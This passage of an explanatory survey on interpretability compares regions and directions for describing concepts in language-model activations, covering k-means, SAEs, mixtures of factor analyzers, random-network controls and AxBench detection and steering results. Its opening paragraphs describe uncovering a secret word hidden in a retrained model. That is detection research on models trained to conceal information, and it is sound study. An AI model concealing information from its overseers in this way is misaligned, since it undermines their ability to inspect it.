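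The count of 19 depends on knowing the answer, because the reported region was chosen as the best of all the candidates. Checking only the two candidates with the largest excess of activations from the retrained model found the word in 13 versions. The result also depends on the layer. For "gold", the word was near the top of the list at layers 16, 28, 32 and 36, but below 8,000th place at layers 20, 24 and 40.

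A separate model also tried to guess the secret word, given tokens from the region with the largest excess as a hint. The hint helped for "gold", "smile" and "moon" but made the guesses worse for "chair", where the region stood for "Sure" and "OK", and for "flag", where the model often answered "banner". The test also had no comparison with a method that doesn't use clusters. The difference between the two models' average activations at the same tokens might have revealed many of the words too, so the result shows that the regions can expose a hidden word but not that they are needed to find it.

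## Are concepts better described as regions or as directions?

Exemplar Partitioning and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) both turn a frozen model's activations into a list of candidate concepts, but a cluster is a region, while an SAE feature is a direction. An activation has a cluster's concept if it lies close enough to the cluster's centre. It has an SAE feature's concept to the degree that it extends along the feature's direction, regardless of its other components. For example, an SAE can describe (4, 0) and (8, 0) as one concept at two strengths, while k-means may put them in different clusters.

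### One formula for several methods

Let $A$ be a matrix with one activation in each row. Many methods for finding concepts approximate it as the product of two other matrices:

$$A \approx UC$$

Each row of $C$ is a concept vector, as long as an activation. Each row of $U$ belongs to one activation and holds its coefficients, which specify how much of each concept vector to add. The methods all look for the $U$ and $C$ that make the total squared error $\lVert A-UC\rVert^2$ small. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) brought the existing methods for image networks under this formula, including the k-means step of ACE. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, list the constraints that tell the methods apart:

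| Method | Coefficients U | Concept vectors C |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | A single 1 in each row, otherwise zeros | Anything |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Anything | Length 1 and at right angles to each other |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | No negative numbers | No negative numbers |
| Sparse autoencoder | Output of an encoder, with few nonzero entries in each row | Usually length 1 |

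K-means replaces each activation with a single row of $C$, its cluster's centroid, so $\lVert A-UC\rVert^2$ is the k-means error from the first section.

NMF becomes a kind of k-means if the columns of $U$ must also be orthogonal. The dot product of two columns is a sum of non-negative terms, so it can be zero only if every term is zero. Each activation can therefore have a positive coefficient for at most one concept.

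### Several concepts in one activation

Suppose activations have two entries, Italian text adds 4 to the first, and recipes add 3 to the second. An Italian letter is at (4, 0), an English recipe at (0, 3) and an Italian recipe at (4, 3). With two clusters, k-means does best by grouping the two Italian texts, for an error of 4.5, which loses the information that one of them is a recipe. If a row of $U$ may contain two 1s, the concept vectors (4, 0) and (0, 3) rebuild all three texts exactly. K-means would need a third cluster for Italian recipes. Ten concepts that can each be present or absent have 1,024 combinations, which would need 1,024 clusters but only ten directions.

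Allowing any coefficients doesn't solve the problem. PCA also rebuilds the three texts exactly, but its first direction is about (0.87, 0.50), a blend of "Italian" and "recipe". The Italian letter gets coefficients of 3.47 and −1.99, so PCA needs both directions to describe a text that has only one of the concepts. NMF recovers (4, 0) and (0, 3), apart from their lengths, because it adds parts without letting them cancel.

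Language models' activations contain negative numbers, which NMF can't represent. Semi-NMF allows negative entries in $C$ but still requires $U$ to be nonnegative. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) applies it to activations inside a transformer's layers, and describes each activation as a sum of parts that may have negative entries. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), semi-NMF is competitive with SAEs in small tests, but few researchers have compared them at large scale.

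The best argument for SAEs is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that each activation is a sum of a few directions from a set much larger than the activation's number of entries. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) restates this hypothesis and then amends it. A space with 1,000 dimensions can hold only 1,000 directions at exact right angles to each other, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles, and these interfere little if few are active at once. A method that allows only one concept vector per activation can't describe a sum of several directions, whatever vectors it learns.

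### Concepts with more than one dimension

Engels and colleagues dispute one part of the hypothesis, that every concept is a single direction. Suppose a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle. Tuesday and Sunday both have the value 0.62 along the direction that points to Monday, so that value doesn't distinguish them. Adding a second direction does, but then each day corresponds to a position on the circle rather than to either direction.

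Any two directions span a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a test for when two dimensions belong together. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude would be separate features if they were independent. Dog breeds with one direction each would also be separate features, because they never occur together. A circle of weekdays meets neither condition, because knowing one coordinate narrows down the other and both are usually nonzero.

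They found such circles by clustering SAE features. An SAE tends to use many features for a two-dimensional concept, because covering the plane with only two would require both to be active, which the sparsity penalty discourages. These features have similar directions. They linked every pair of features whose directions had a cosine similarity above a threshold, and treated each connected group as a cluster. They then rebuilt the activations from one cluster's features alone and inspected the result. In GPT-2, days, months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle, in order. These clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th of 1,000 on an automatic score for irreducibility.

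To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems. They then moved the activation for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the model's answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. The plane found by clustering SAE features at layer 8 worked somewhat less well than a circle fitted directly with labels (an average shift of 2.01 against 2.58). At layer 6, however, the same plane still worked, while the fitted circle had no effect.

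GPT-2 also has the circles, but it solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, so finding a clean shape in a model's activations doesn't show that the model can compute with it. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable features of this kind. They can't say whether such features are rare, whether they have more than two dimensions, or whether their clustering missed them.

### Clustering SAE features

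Grouping features by direction can miss features that belong together. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies manifolds, meaning curved, low-dimensional shapes in the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can represent a manifold in several ways. In capture, the same few features are active everywhere on the shape and together span it. In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch, so a circle of the days of the week becomes seven unrelated features, one for each day. Dilution lies in between, with many overlapping features and no compact group.

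They trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and found mostly dilution. Years, for example, were spread over some features that fired on every tenth year and others that fired on a decade. The SAEs explained more than 85 percent of the variance in the activations, so good reconstruction didn't prevent the concept from being split across features.

Two features that cover neighbouring stretches of a curve needn't point in similar directions, but their activity is related, because they take turns. Bhalla and colleagues therefore grouped features using the Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets:

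$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if feature *i* is active and −1 if it isn't, $h_i$ accounts for how often it is active, and the coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between features *i* and *j*. With only two features, $h$ at zero and a coupling of 1, both being active is about 7.4 ($e^2$) times as likely as only the first being active. A coupling of −1 reverses the ratio. Strong couplings of either sign suggest that two features describe the same shape.

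For nine features known to describe colours, weekdays or temperature, the couplings separated the three groups cleanly, but cosine similarity did not. When applied to a whole SAE, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found another for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. The nine-feature test is small, and Bhalla and colleagues call the procedure a workaround because features that respond to several things blur the couplings.

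Density-based clustering also groups only some SAE features. *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters*, an informal report, found a cluster of 17 features in GPT-2 for compass directions, another for weekdays, and a third with 11 features that made sense only together. Automatic descriptions of those 11 mentioned olive oil, punctuation and numerical values, but together the features responded to cooking instructions. The algorithm left over 90 percent of the features for Gemma-2-2B outside every cluster, and at least 65 percent of those for GPT-2. Tuononen and colleagues had a similar problem with ResNet-50.

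SAE activations can also be clustered. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) linked prompts with similar SAE activations into a graph and looked for communities in it. This recovered the prompts' languages more reliably than standard clustering methods.

### The mixture of factor analyzers

Another approach keeps the regions and gives each one a few directions of its own. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, apply a statistical model from the 1990s, the mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), to language models. It describes how an activation $x$ arises. First, choose a region *k* with probability $\pi_k$. Then compute

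$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the region's centroid. The columns of $W_k$, called loadings, are the directions in which the region stretches, and $z$ is a short list of standard normal numbers that sets the position along them. The noise $\epsilon$ is also normal and independent for each entry of the activation, with variances on the diagonal of a matrix $\Psi$ that all regions share. Each region is therefore a Gaussian cloud with covariance $C_k = W_kW_k^\top + \Psi$, and the density of all activations is

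$$p(x) = \sum_k \pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)$$

Shafran and colleagues initialize the centroids with k-means, the loadings with random values, and all regions with equal probability. Gradient descent then adjusts everything except the frozen language model to make the observed activations as probable as possible. The result depends on where the centroids start. Centroids that started at random positions ended up closer together and fitted the data worse. Centroids that started at randomly chosen activations converged quickly but covered the data less evenly than those initialized with k-means.

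The probability that an activation came from region *k* is its responsibility:

$$r_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(x\mid\mu_k,C_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathcal{N}(x\mid\mu_j,C_j)}$$

This is a soft assignment that accounts for a region's shape. Suppose activations are single numbers, and two equally common regions have centres at 1 and 6. The first is wide, with a variance of 9, and the second is narrow, with a variance of 0.25. K-means would assign an activation at 4.5 to the narrow region, whose centre is closer. But 4.5 is three of the narrow region's standard deviations from 6 and only about 1.2 of the wide region's from 1, so the responsibilities are 0.88 for the wide region and 0.12 for the narrow one.

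Within a region, the model estimates the position along the loadings as

$$\hat z_k = (I + W_k^\top\Psi^{-1}W_k)^{-1}W_k^\top\Psi^{-1}(x-\mu_k)$$

and rebuilds the activation as the centroid plus a local offset, $\mu_k + W_k\hat z_k$, weighted by responsibility if several regions share it. If the noise variance in the example is 0.25, the other 8.75 of the wide region's variance comes from its loading. The offset is then 3.5 × 8.75/9 = 3.40, so the region describes 4.5 as 1 + 3.40 and attributes the remaining 0.10 to noise.

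The result also fits the shared formula, with $C$ containing every centroid and loading. A loading can contribute to an activation only to the extent that its region is responsible for that activation. Rotating a region's loadings among themselves leaves its covariance unchanged, so a single loading has no fixed meaning and only the subspace the loadings span is well defined.

### What the regions contain

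Shafran and colleagues trained 12 such models, each on 100 million activations from the Pile. They used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions and ten loadings per region. The largest models therefore have 352,000 vectors.

Regions can be narrow, covering one word or phrase, or broad, covering a theme. One narrow region in Llama centres on the word "National". Moving an activation towards its centroid makes words such as "Museum", "Institute" and "Championship" more likely, while its loadings favour sports leagues, historic registers or committees. One broad region covers film and book genres, and its loadings separate fantasy from television and from detective stories. Most of Llama's regions stayed broad even when there were 32,000. Gemma's were more often narrow, increasingly so as the number of regions grew. Shafran and colleagues suggest that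 Gemma groups activations more by word and Llama more by meaning. Human annotators agreed perfectly about which regions were narrow, but only weakly about whether a loading tracked meaning or form (kappa 0.29).

A broad concept often covers several regions. "Emotions", for instance, consisted of neighbouring regions for happiness, surprise and other emotions. A language model judged that, of 670 regions, 61 percent shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours and 20 percent with all three. These figures are hard to interpret without the rate for regions picked at random. They do suggest that a region is often smaller than the concept a person would name, so clustering can split concepts, as SAEs do.

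The local offsets clearly improve on plain clustering. This table gives the mean squared error of the rebuilt activations for the largest models, with large public SAEs for comparison:

| Layer | K-means | MFA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 1.104 | 0.800 | 0.592 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 5.966 | 4.477 | 4.595 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.023 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.066 | 0.045 | 0.038 |

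The paper states that SAEs always rebuild activations better, but its numbers include two exceptions. At layer 8 of Llama, even k-means beat the SAE, which probably means the SAE fitted those activations badly. An MFA can also fail on unfamiliar text, because it assigns an unusual activation to some region even if none fits. The density $p(x)$ would be low in such cases, though, and could serve as a warning that k-means doesn't provide.

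Shafran and colleagues also estimated how much of each decomposition people can interpret, weighting the parts by size. The share was 96 percent for the MFA and 29 percent for the SAEs, over 50 activations per method. An SAE feature counted as interpretable if its existing description fitted the text, while a local offset counted if the activation resembled its nearest neighbours in the region more than the farthest points, which is probably an easier test to pass.

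### Localisation and steering

Localisation means finding the part of an activation that holds one particular variable, such as the country a city is in. A researcher selects some of a method's vectors, changes the activation only along these, and measures how often the model's answer changes as it should. Labelled examples select the vectors for both SAEs and MFAs, so only the vectors themselves come from unsupervised training. Two further methods use labels throughout. Desiderata-based masking (DBM) learns which of a model's own units to change, and DAS learns a subspace. The first three variables below are attributes of places, and the last is the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question:

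| Accuracy in percent | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
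| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The MFA beat the SAE in every comparison and came close to DAS on the attributes of places. But the MFAs were small, with 25 to 250 regions, and were trained on the benchmark's own training texts, while the SAEs were trained on general text. The results for places are also weak evidence for regions, because a single factor analyzer, which has loadings but no clusters, matched the MFA on them. At least on Gemma, an MFA restricted to its centroids did too, so either the loadings or the centroids were enough on their own.

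The results for answer position are more informative. The single factor analyzer reached only about 35 percent on both models. On Gemma, the centroids alone reached 39 percent, while the full MFA reached 80.2 percent. Answer position therefore seems to need directions that depend on the region. But plain PCA beat the MFA on Llama, and DAS was far ahead of both.

For steering, Shafran and colleagues moved the activation part of the way to a centroid:

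$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\mu$$

With $x$ = (2, 6), $\mu$ = (10, 0) and $\alpha$ = 0.5, the result is (6, 3). Adding half of the centroid as a direction would instead give (7, 6), which keeps all of the original activation. Adding is the usual method for SAE features and worked better for them here, but it cut the average score for centroids from 0.24 to 0.12. This is good evidence that a centroid works as a place in activation space and that its direction alone is not enough.

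The models continued the prompt "I think that" under many steering strengths, and a language model rated the best continuations for fluency and for how well they expressed the concept. The median score for MFA centroids was about twice that of SAEs on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, with layer 8 as an exception. The centroids also usually beat directions computed from labelled examples as the difference between two averages. The supervised method ReFT-r1 did better than all of these, as did naming the concept in the prompt. The centroids' advantage came from expressing the concept more strongly, but their continuations were less fluent on Gemma (0.84 to 0.90, against 0.97 to 1.00 for the SAEs). Increasing the number of regions from 1,000 to 32,000 did not consistently improve the results.

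### Very small autoencoders for reasoning steps

An SAE with very few features behaves much like a clustering method. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used such SAEs to sort the reasoning steps that thinking models write out before they answer, such as checking an intermediate result, backtracking or setting a subgoal. They averaged the activations within each sentence and trained SAEs with only 5 to 50 features. They limited how many features could be active at once, assuming that a sentence belongs to one to three categories, whereas k-means assigns each sentence to only one.

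They then had a language model name each category and rate the set on whether the names allow sentences to be sorted correctly, whether the categories cover the sentences, and whether the categories overlap. The combined score kept rising with the number of categories but began to level off at 10 to 20, and they chose 5 to 15 categories for each of nine models. As with the elbow in k-means, this choice involves some judgement.

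The small size made the categories much more stable. In one such SAE with 15 features, 93.3 percent of the features had a match across five training runs with different random starts, compared with about 30 percent for the large SAE that Paulo and Belrose trained on Llama. For the same model, 14 of the 15 categories matched a label written by people.

Venhoff and colleagues tested the categories by using them to steer the base model from which a thinking model was made. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, they used the most active SAE feature to determine a category, then changed the base model's activation with a steering vector for that category. For thinking models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, this closed about 76 percent of the accuracy gap between the two models on mathematics problems. For models trained to imitate another model's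 reasoning, it closed 11 percent. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already had. The results are less direct evidence for the categories themselves, because the steering vectors were fitted to the thinking model's next tokens rather than taken from the SAE, and the thinking model also determined where to steer.

### Clustering differences

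K-means can also find directions when it clusters differences between activations. In the earlier example, subtracting the Italian letter from the Italian recipe gives (4, 3) − (4, 0) = (0, 3), the direction for "recipe". The Italian part cancels, so an English recipe and an English letter give the same difference. A cluster of differences can therefore represent a concept that occurs alongside many others.

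Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025) build a method on this in *The Deleuzian Representation Hypothesis*, named after the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who described concepts as differences. The method pairs activations at random, using each once on each side of the subtraction, then runs k-means on the differences and treats the centroids as concept vectors. Some differences point in directions where most activations are near zero and a few are very large. These differences dominate Euclidean distance and produce redundant clusters, so the method divides each difference's weight by the skewness of the activations along it, a measure of how lopsided their values are. If four of five activations have the value 0 and the fifth has 10, the skewness is 1.5 and the weight is 0.67.

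Cornet and colleagues tested 6,144 concepts per network on labelled images, text and sound. For each label, they found the one concept that predicted it best and recorded the prediction error. Their method had the lowest error of the unsupervised methods on 13 of 20 tasks, including several kinds of SAE. Two of the tasks show what each ingredient contributes:

| Input and method | Paintings, CLIP | Names in text, DeBERTa |
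|---|---|---|
| Activations, SAE | 0.0125 | 0.0839 |
| Activations, weighted k-means | 0.0133 | 0.1184 |
| Differences, SAE | 0.0134 | 0.1093 |
| Differences, plain k-means | 0.0128 | 0.0841 |
| Differences, weighted k-means | 0.0119 | 0.0665 |

Using differences between activations helped k-means but hurt the SAE, which already separates a sum into parts. The centroids of raw activations also pointed in very similar directions, as expected if activations share a large common part. Subtracting the average activation first, as Exemplar Partitioning does, might have given k-means some of the same improvement. All of these scores give credit for a concept only if it matches an existing label. The method also assumes that concepts are straight directions, so it would have the same trouble as an SAE with weekdays arranged in a circle.

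### The case for each description

The strongest argument for directions is that concepts combine. "Italian" can occur in a recipe, a legal text or a code comment, and a single direction can represent it in all of them. An MFA's regions share no vectors, so it has to learn "Italian" separately in each one, as a centroid or a loading. If most of what a model represents about a token is a sum of reusable parts, a list of regions will be long and repetitive, even if each region fits well.

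Regions describe concepts better than directions when the same change in activation means different things in different parts of activation space. For example, the loading that separates sports leagues from committees near "National" may have no meaning elsewhere, and the answer-position results suggest that some variables are accessible only through such local directions. A region can also represent a multidimensional concept as a single object, whereas an SAE splits it across features that a person then has to recombine.

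The two descriptions don't exclude each other. Bhalla and colleagues write an activation as

$$x = \sum_{i\in S} f_i(m_i)$$

where $S$ is the small set of concepts that are present, each concept has its own shape, and $f_i(m_i)$ is the activation's position on shape *i*. If every shape is a straight line from the origin, this is the sum of directions that SAEs assume. If only one concept is present at a time and its shape is a small cloud, it is a cluster. Weekdays in Italian text would be a point on a circle plus a step along a line, which neither k-means nor a single SAE feature can represent. Bhalla and colleagues offer this as a model to reason with and don't claim that networks obey it. In artificial data built this way, with 48 known shapes, SAEs captured the shapes best when about four features could be active at once. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared features, and with more, each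 shape was diluted over many. No SAE they trained on Llama reached the compact state, and they know of no method yet that learns such shapes directly.

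## How can a cluster be shown to be a concept that the network uses?

A clustering algorithm only returns groups of activations. A person or a language model then names each group, and the name can stand for three different claims. One is that the group is coherent, so that people can see what its members share. Another is that it detects a concept, so that closeness to the group predicts whether a text contains the concept. The last is that the network's output depends on it. Each claim needs its own test, and each test can mislead:

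| Claim | Usual test | What a good result can miss |
|---|---|---|
| People find the cluster coherent | A judge tells its members from a mixed group | The members may share only a word, and an untrained network might group them too |
| The cluster detects a named concept | Closeness to the cluster predicts labels on new texts | Something that merely accompanies the concept may do the detecting |
| The output depends on the cluster | Researchers remove or insert the cluster's vector and watch the output | Other vectors might have the same effect, or the network might never reach that state by itself |

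### Shared meaning or shared words

The human tests of ACE and the decoy test on Qwen2.5 show that judges can tell a real cluster from a mixture. Judges should also fail when the clusters are not real, and *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) checks this. PRISM describes what a unit in a language model responds to by clustering texts and naming each cluster. When the researchers shuffled the texts among clusters of the same sizes, the descriptions scored close to chance.

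However, shuffling removes shared words as well as shared meaning, so this control doesn't show which one the judge relied on. Twenty passages with "in" highlighted are easy to distinguish from 20 with different words highlighted, even if the network does nothing special with "in". A harder test would use only the three Qwen2.5 clusters that contained "in", so that the same word is highlighted in every passage and the judge has to recognise the context.

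### The test with untrained networks

An untrained network has learned no concepts, so a method that finds concepts there as convincing as those in a trained network is measuring something else. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs this way in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, comparing Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with three random versions of each. The first replaced all the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The second was the same, except that it kept the trained token embeddings. The third was Pythia before its first training step.

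They trained SAEs on every version and scored 100 features from each SAE. They gave a language model texts on which a feature was active, and it wrote an explanation of the feature. They then gave it passages with some tokens marked, and it judged whether the marks fitted the explanation. The score was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correctly marked passage gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrongly marked one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

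For Pythia-6.9B, the curves behind these scores overlapped for the trained and random models. The scores fell to about chance only in another control, which gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. Earlier studies of one-layer language models and of networks trained on chess games also found a clear advantage for trained networks.

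The features of the trained and random networks did differ. Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of the tokens on which each feature was most active. The entropy is log₂ 20 = 4.3 bits if a feature is equally active on 20 different tokens, and 0 if it responds only to "in". In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, while in random ones it tended to be lower and didn't rise. The random networks' features mostly detected one or a few tokens, which is easy to explain and check, so the judge gave them good scores. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs learn something from trained models, though SAEs may still do so.

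The same objection probably applies to clusters. A token enters a random network as the same vector each time, so its activations in different sentences should stay fairly close together, and k-means could group them. A judge would find a cluster of "in" or "was" coherent. If the random network keeps its trained embeddings, "cat" and "dog" may also start close together, so even a cluster of animals wouldn't prove that the layers above had learned anything.

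No published study seems to have run this test on clusters of a language model's activations. Gordon and colleagues ran a control that replaced their sampling procedure with plain noise, but it kept the trained network. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) comes closest, though its method looks for features in small sets of a model's raw activation entries and doesn't cluster. Its average scores were 0.76 to 0.84 in trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 in random ones. When searching without labels, the method found no features in random versions of Qwen and Gemma, and one in a random version of Mistral, where the feature's tokens ("widely", "itched", "installed") had nothing in common. So some methods pass the test, but we don't know whether k-means would. Finding out would take little work, since it only requires using the same algorithm, number of clusters and judge on both the trained and random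 networks.

A related control keeps the trained language model but randomises parts of the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), these partly random SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), predicting labels from a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). The equivalent for clustering would be to use randomly chosen activations as centres, without further fitting, and measure how much worse the clusters are than fitted ones.

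Finding the same structure in several networks doesn't show that they use it either. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found that even untrained image networks share dimensions far more than expected by chance. Trained networks were better at predicting activity in the part of the macaque brain that recognises objects, with a correlation of 0.36, against 0.16 for untrained ones.

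### Detecting named concepts with AxBench

Detection is easier to score than coherence because it needs labelled texts rather than a judge's impression. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the standard benchmark, with 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models. Each concept is a short phrase, such as "references to debugging processes and tools". GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts that contain the concept, and the negative texts are ordinary answers from the Gemma model. The test set also has hard negatives, which use a related word in a sense that doesn't fit the concept.

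In *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rumbelow ran the detection test on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B-it, the chat version of Gemma-2-2B. Each concept had 144 labelled training texts, half of them positive. A region's score for a text was the highest cosine similarity between the region's mean and any token in the text. For each concept, Rumbelow kept the region with the best AUROC on the training texts and tested it on 36 new positive and 36 new negative texts. An AUROC of 0.937 means that the positive text scores higher in about 1,214 of the 1,296 possible pairs of one positive and one negative test text.

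The table gives the average AUROC over the 500 concepts. The last column gives Wu and colleagues' steering score at the same layer. This score runs from 0 to 2 and combines how well the output expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently.

| Method | Use of labelled texts | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | Learns a direction | 0.965 | 0.509 |
| Difference of two averages | Computes a direction | 0.946 | 0.178 |
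| Linear probe | Learns a direction | 0.946 | 0.091 |
| Exemplar Partitioning | Select a region | 0.937 | no score |
| Word counts | Train a classifier | 0.931 | not applicable |
| Prompting | None, the prompt names the concept | 0.921 | 0.731 |
| SAE, best feature | Select a feature | 0.911 | 0.132 |
| SAE, feature the concept came from | None | 0.755 | 0.151 |

A region chosen from a ready-made list therefore detects a concept almost as well as a direction fitted to that concept. The comparison with SAEs is fairly even, because the best SAE feature was chosen by the same procedure from a larger list (16,384 features against 5,796 regions). The regions did have one advantage, because no SAEs existed for the chat version of Gemma and the comparison used SAEs trained on the base version.

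The word-count classifier reaches 0.931 using only which words occur in a text. Wu and colleagues note that it exploits statistical quirks of machine-written text. A region could therefore score 0.937 by responding to typical vocabulary. The hard negatives limit this but evidently don't prevent it.

The concepts also come from automatic descriptions of SAE features. Wu and colleagues say that such descriptions lean towards single tokens and miss more abstract ideas. They attribute part of the SAEs' poor results to these descriptions, because a feature can't match a description that is wrong. The lean towards single tokens may help clusters, since regions that follow single tokens are common. But a cluster gets no credit for a concept that no SAE feature describes, even if the concept is real.

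### How many clusters?

The AxBench result depends on the distance threshold, which determines the number of regions. It also depends on whether the region's mean or its exemplar, the activation that started the region, does the detecting:

| Regions | AUROC with region means | AUROC with exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| 226 | 0.889 | 0.866 |
| 686 | 0.919 | 0.864 |
| 2,037 | 0.915 | 0.842 |
| 5,796 | 0.937 | 0.832 |
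| 18,674 | 0.930 | 0.914 |

The headline score is the highest of these ten, and five of the ten beat the best SAE feature's 0.911. But a region can detect a concept well without standing for it, as the first row shows. The score there is 0.889, even though there are only 226 regions for 500 concepts, so each region has to be used for more than two concepts on average. A region for computer code in general may separate texts about debugging from most other texts without being a region for debugging.

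The best number of regions differs between tests. At layer 12 of the base model, Rumbelow trained classifiers to predict labels such as a text's topic or language from the share of its tokens in each region. With 203 regions, they reached 82 percent of the accuracy of classifiers trained on the full activations, and with 20,295 they reached 90.5 percent. But about 20 percent of the 203 regions had a close counterpart among SAE features, compared with only 11 percent of the 20,295. In Shafran and colleagues' steering tests, using more regions did not consistently improve the results.

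A concept that always affects the activation less than the concepts that occur with it may never get a cluster of its own, however many clusters the researcher picks. Rumbelow gives an example in which the activation at a colour word depends heavily on the colour, less on the language of the sentence and least on the word's grammatical role. A coarse partition gives one region per colour, with French and English words together. A finer one splits each colour by language, and a still finer one splits those regions by grammatical role. No partition gives a region for "French" across all colours. Since "red" and "French red" are both reasonable groups, a good score at one setting can't show that the network uses that boundary.

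### Only the strongest activations are reliable

K-means assigns every token to some cluster, so it is unsafe to assume that each member is an instance of the cluster's concept. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* shows why. It used images and texts in which people had marked where a concept occurs, and scored every token by the dot product of its activation with the concept's vector. Most tokens inside a marked region scored no higher than tokens from samples without the concept. Even at the best depth, on a set of photographs with labelled materials, only about 40 percent of the tokens inside exceeded the 98th percentile of those outside.

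The highest-scoring tokens gave the most reliable evidence that a concept was present. When the researchers varied the threshold, detection was usually best if only the top 5 to 10 percent of in-concept tokens passed it. Lower thresholds caught more true tokens but also too many false ones.

They trace this to attention heads that look for a concept and then write more of it into the tokens that have it. If $s_i$ is the concept score of token *i*, such a head changes it to

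$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda\sum_j \alpha_{ij}s_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} \propto e^{\gamma s_i s_j}$$

where $\gamma$ sets how selectively the head attends and $\lambda$ how much it writes. Take 20 tokens with a score of 0, one with 1 and one with 2, and let $\gamma$ = 1 and $\lambda$ = 0.5. The scores become 0.07, 1.29 and 2.71. The gap between the top two has grown from 1 to 1.42, and the gap below them only to 1.22, so the strongest token pulls away. The researchers found at least one head of this kind for every concept in every model they studied. Removing these heads shrank the gap between the top tokens and typical ones more than removing random heads did, in 80 of 83 combinations of concept and model.

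K-means centroids worked as concept vectors too. For each concept, the researchers picked the centroid that did best on labelled validation data, so labels entered here in the same way as in AxBench. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of detections that are right with the share of true cases found. They come from Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, and the last column is a linear classifier trained on the labels, also judged by its strongest token:

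| Data | K-means, average over tokens | K-means, strongest token | Trained classifier, strongest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (everyday photographs) | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Pascal (objects and their parts) | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| OpenSurfaces (materials) | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| PERSUADE (parts of an argument) | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan (software reviews) | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions (emotions) | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
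| iSarcasm (sarcastic posts) | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.92 |

On the first six datasets, using the strongest token beat using the average by 6 to 21 points, and it also beat asking the model directly whether the concept was present. The researchers don't know why sarcasm is the exception, but they suspect their data, because GPT-4o had added neutral sentences around the original tweets. Most of the k-means scores are close to the trained classifier's, which is good evidence that centroids can detect concepts that people have named.

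The result also matters for the coherence tests, because a judge who reads the 20 passages nearest to a centroid sees the part of the cluster where the concept is clearest. The name that fits those passages may not fit a typical member, so counting every member as an instance of "joy" would overstate how often the network represents joy.

### Changing the output

In AxBench, good detection didn't lead to good steering. The linear probe had one of the best detection scores and the worst steering score in the table. A probe learns any difference that separates texts with the concept from texts without it, including differences that later layers ignore. Using labels to select the best SAE feature improved detection from 0.755 to 0.911 but lowered steering from 0.151 to 0.132. Using data from Stack Exchange forums, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the low ranking of SAEs and reports that they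 can outperform simple baselines.

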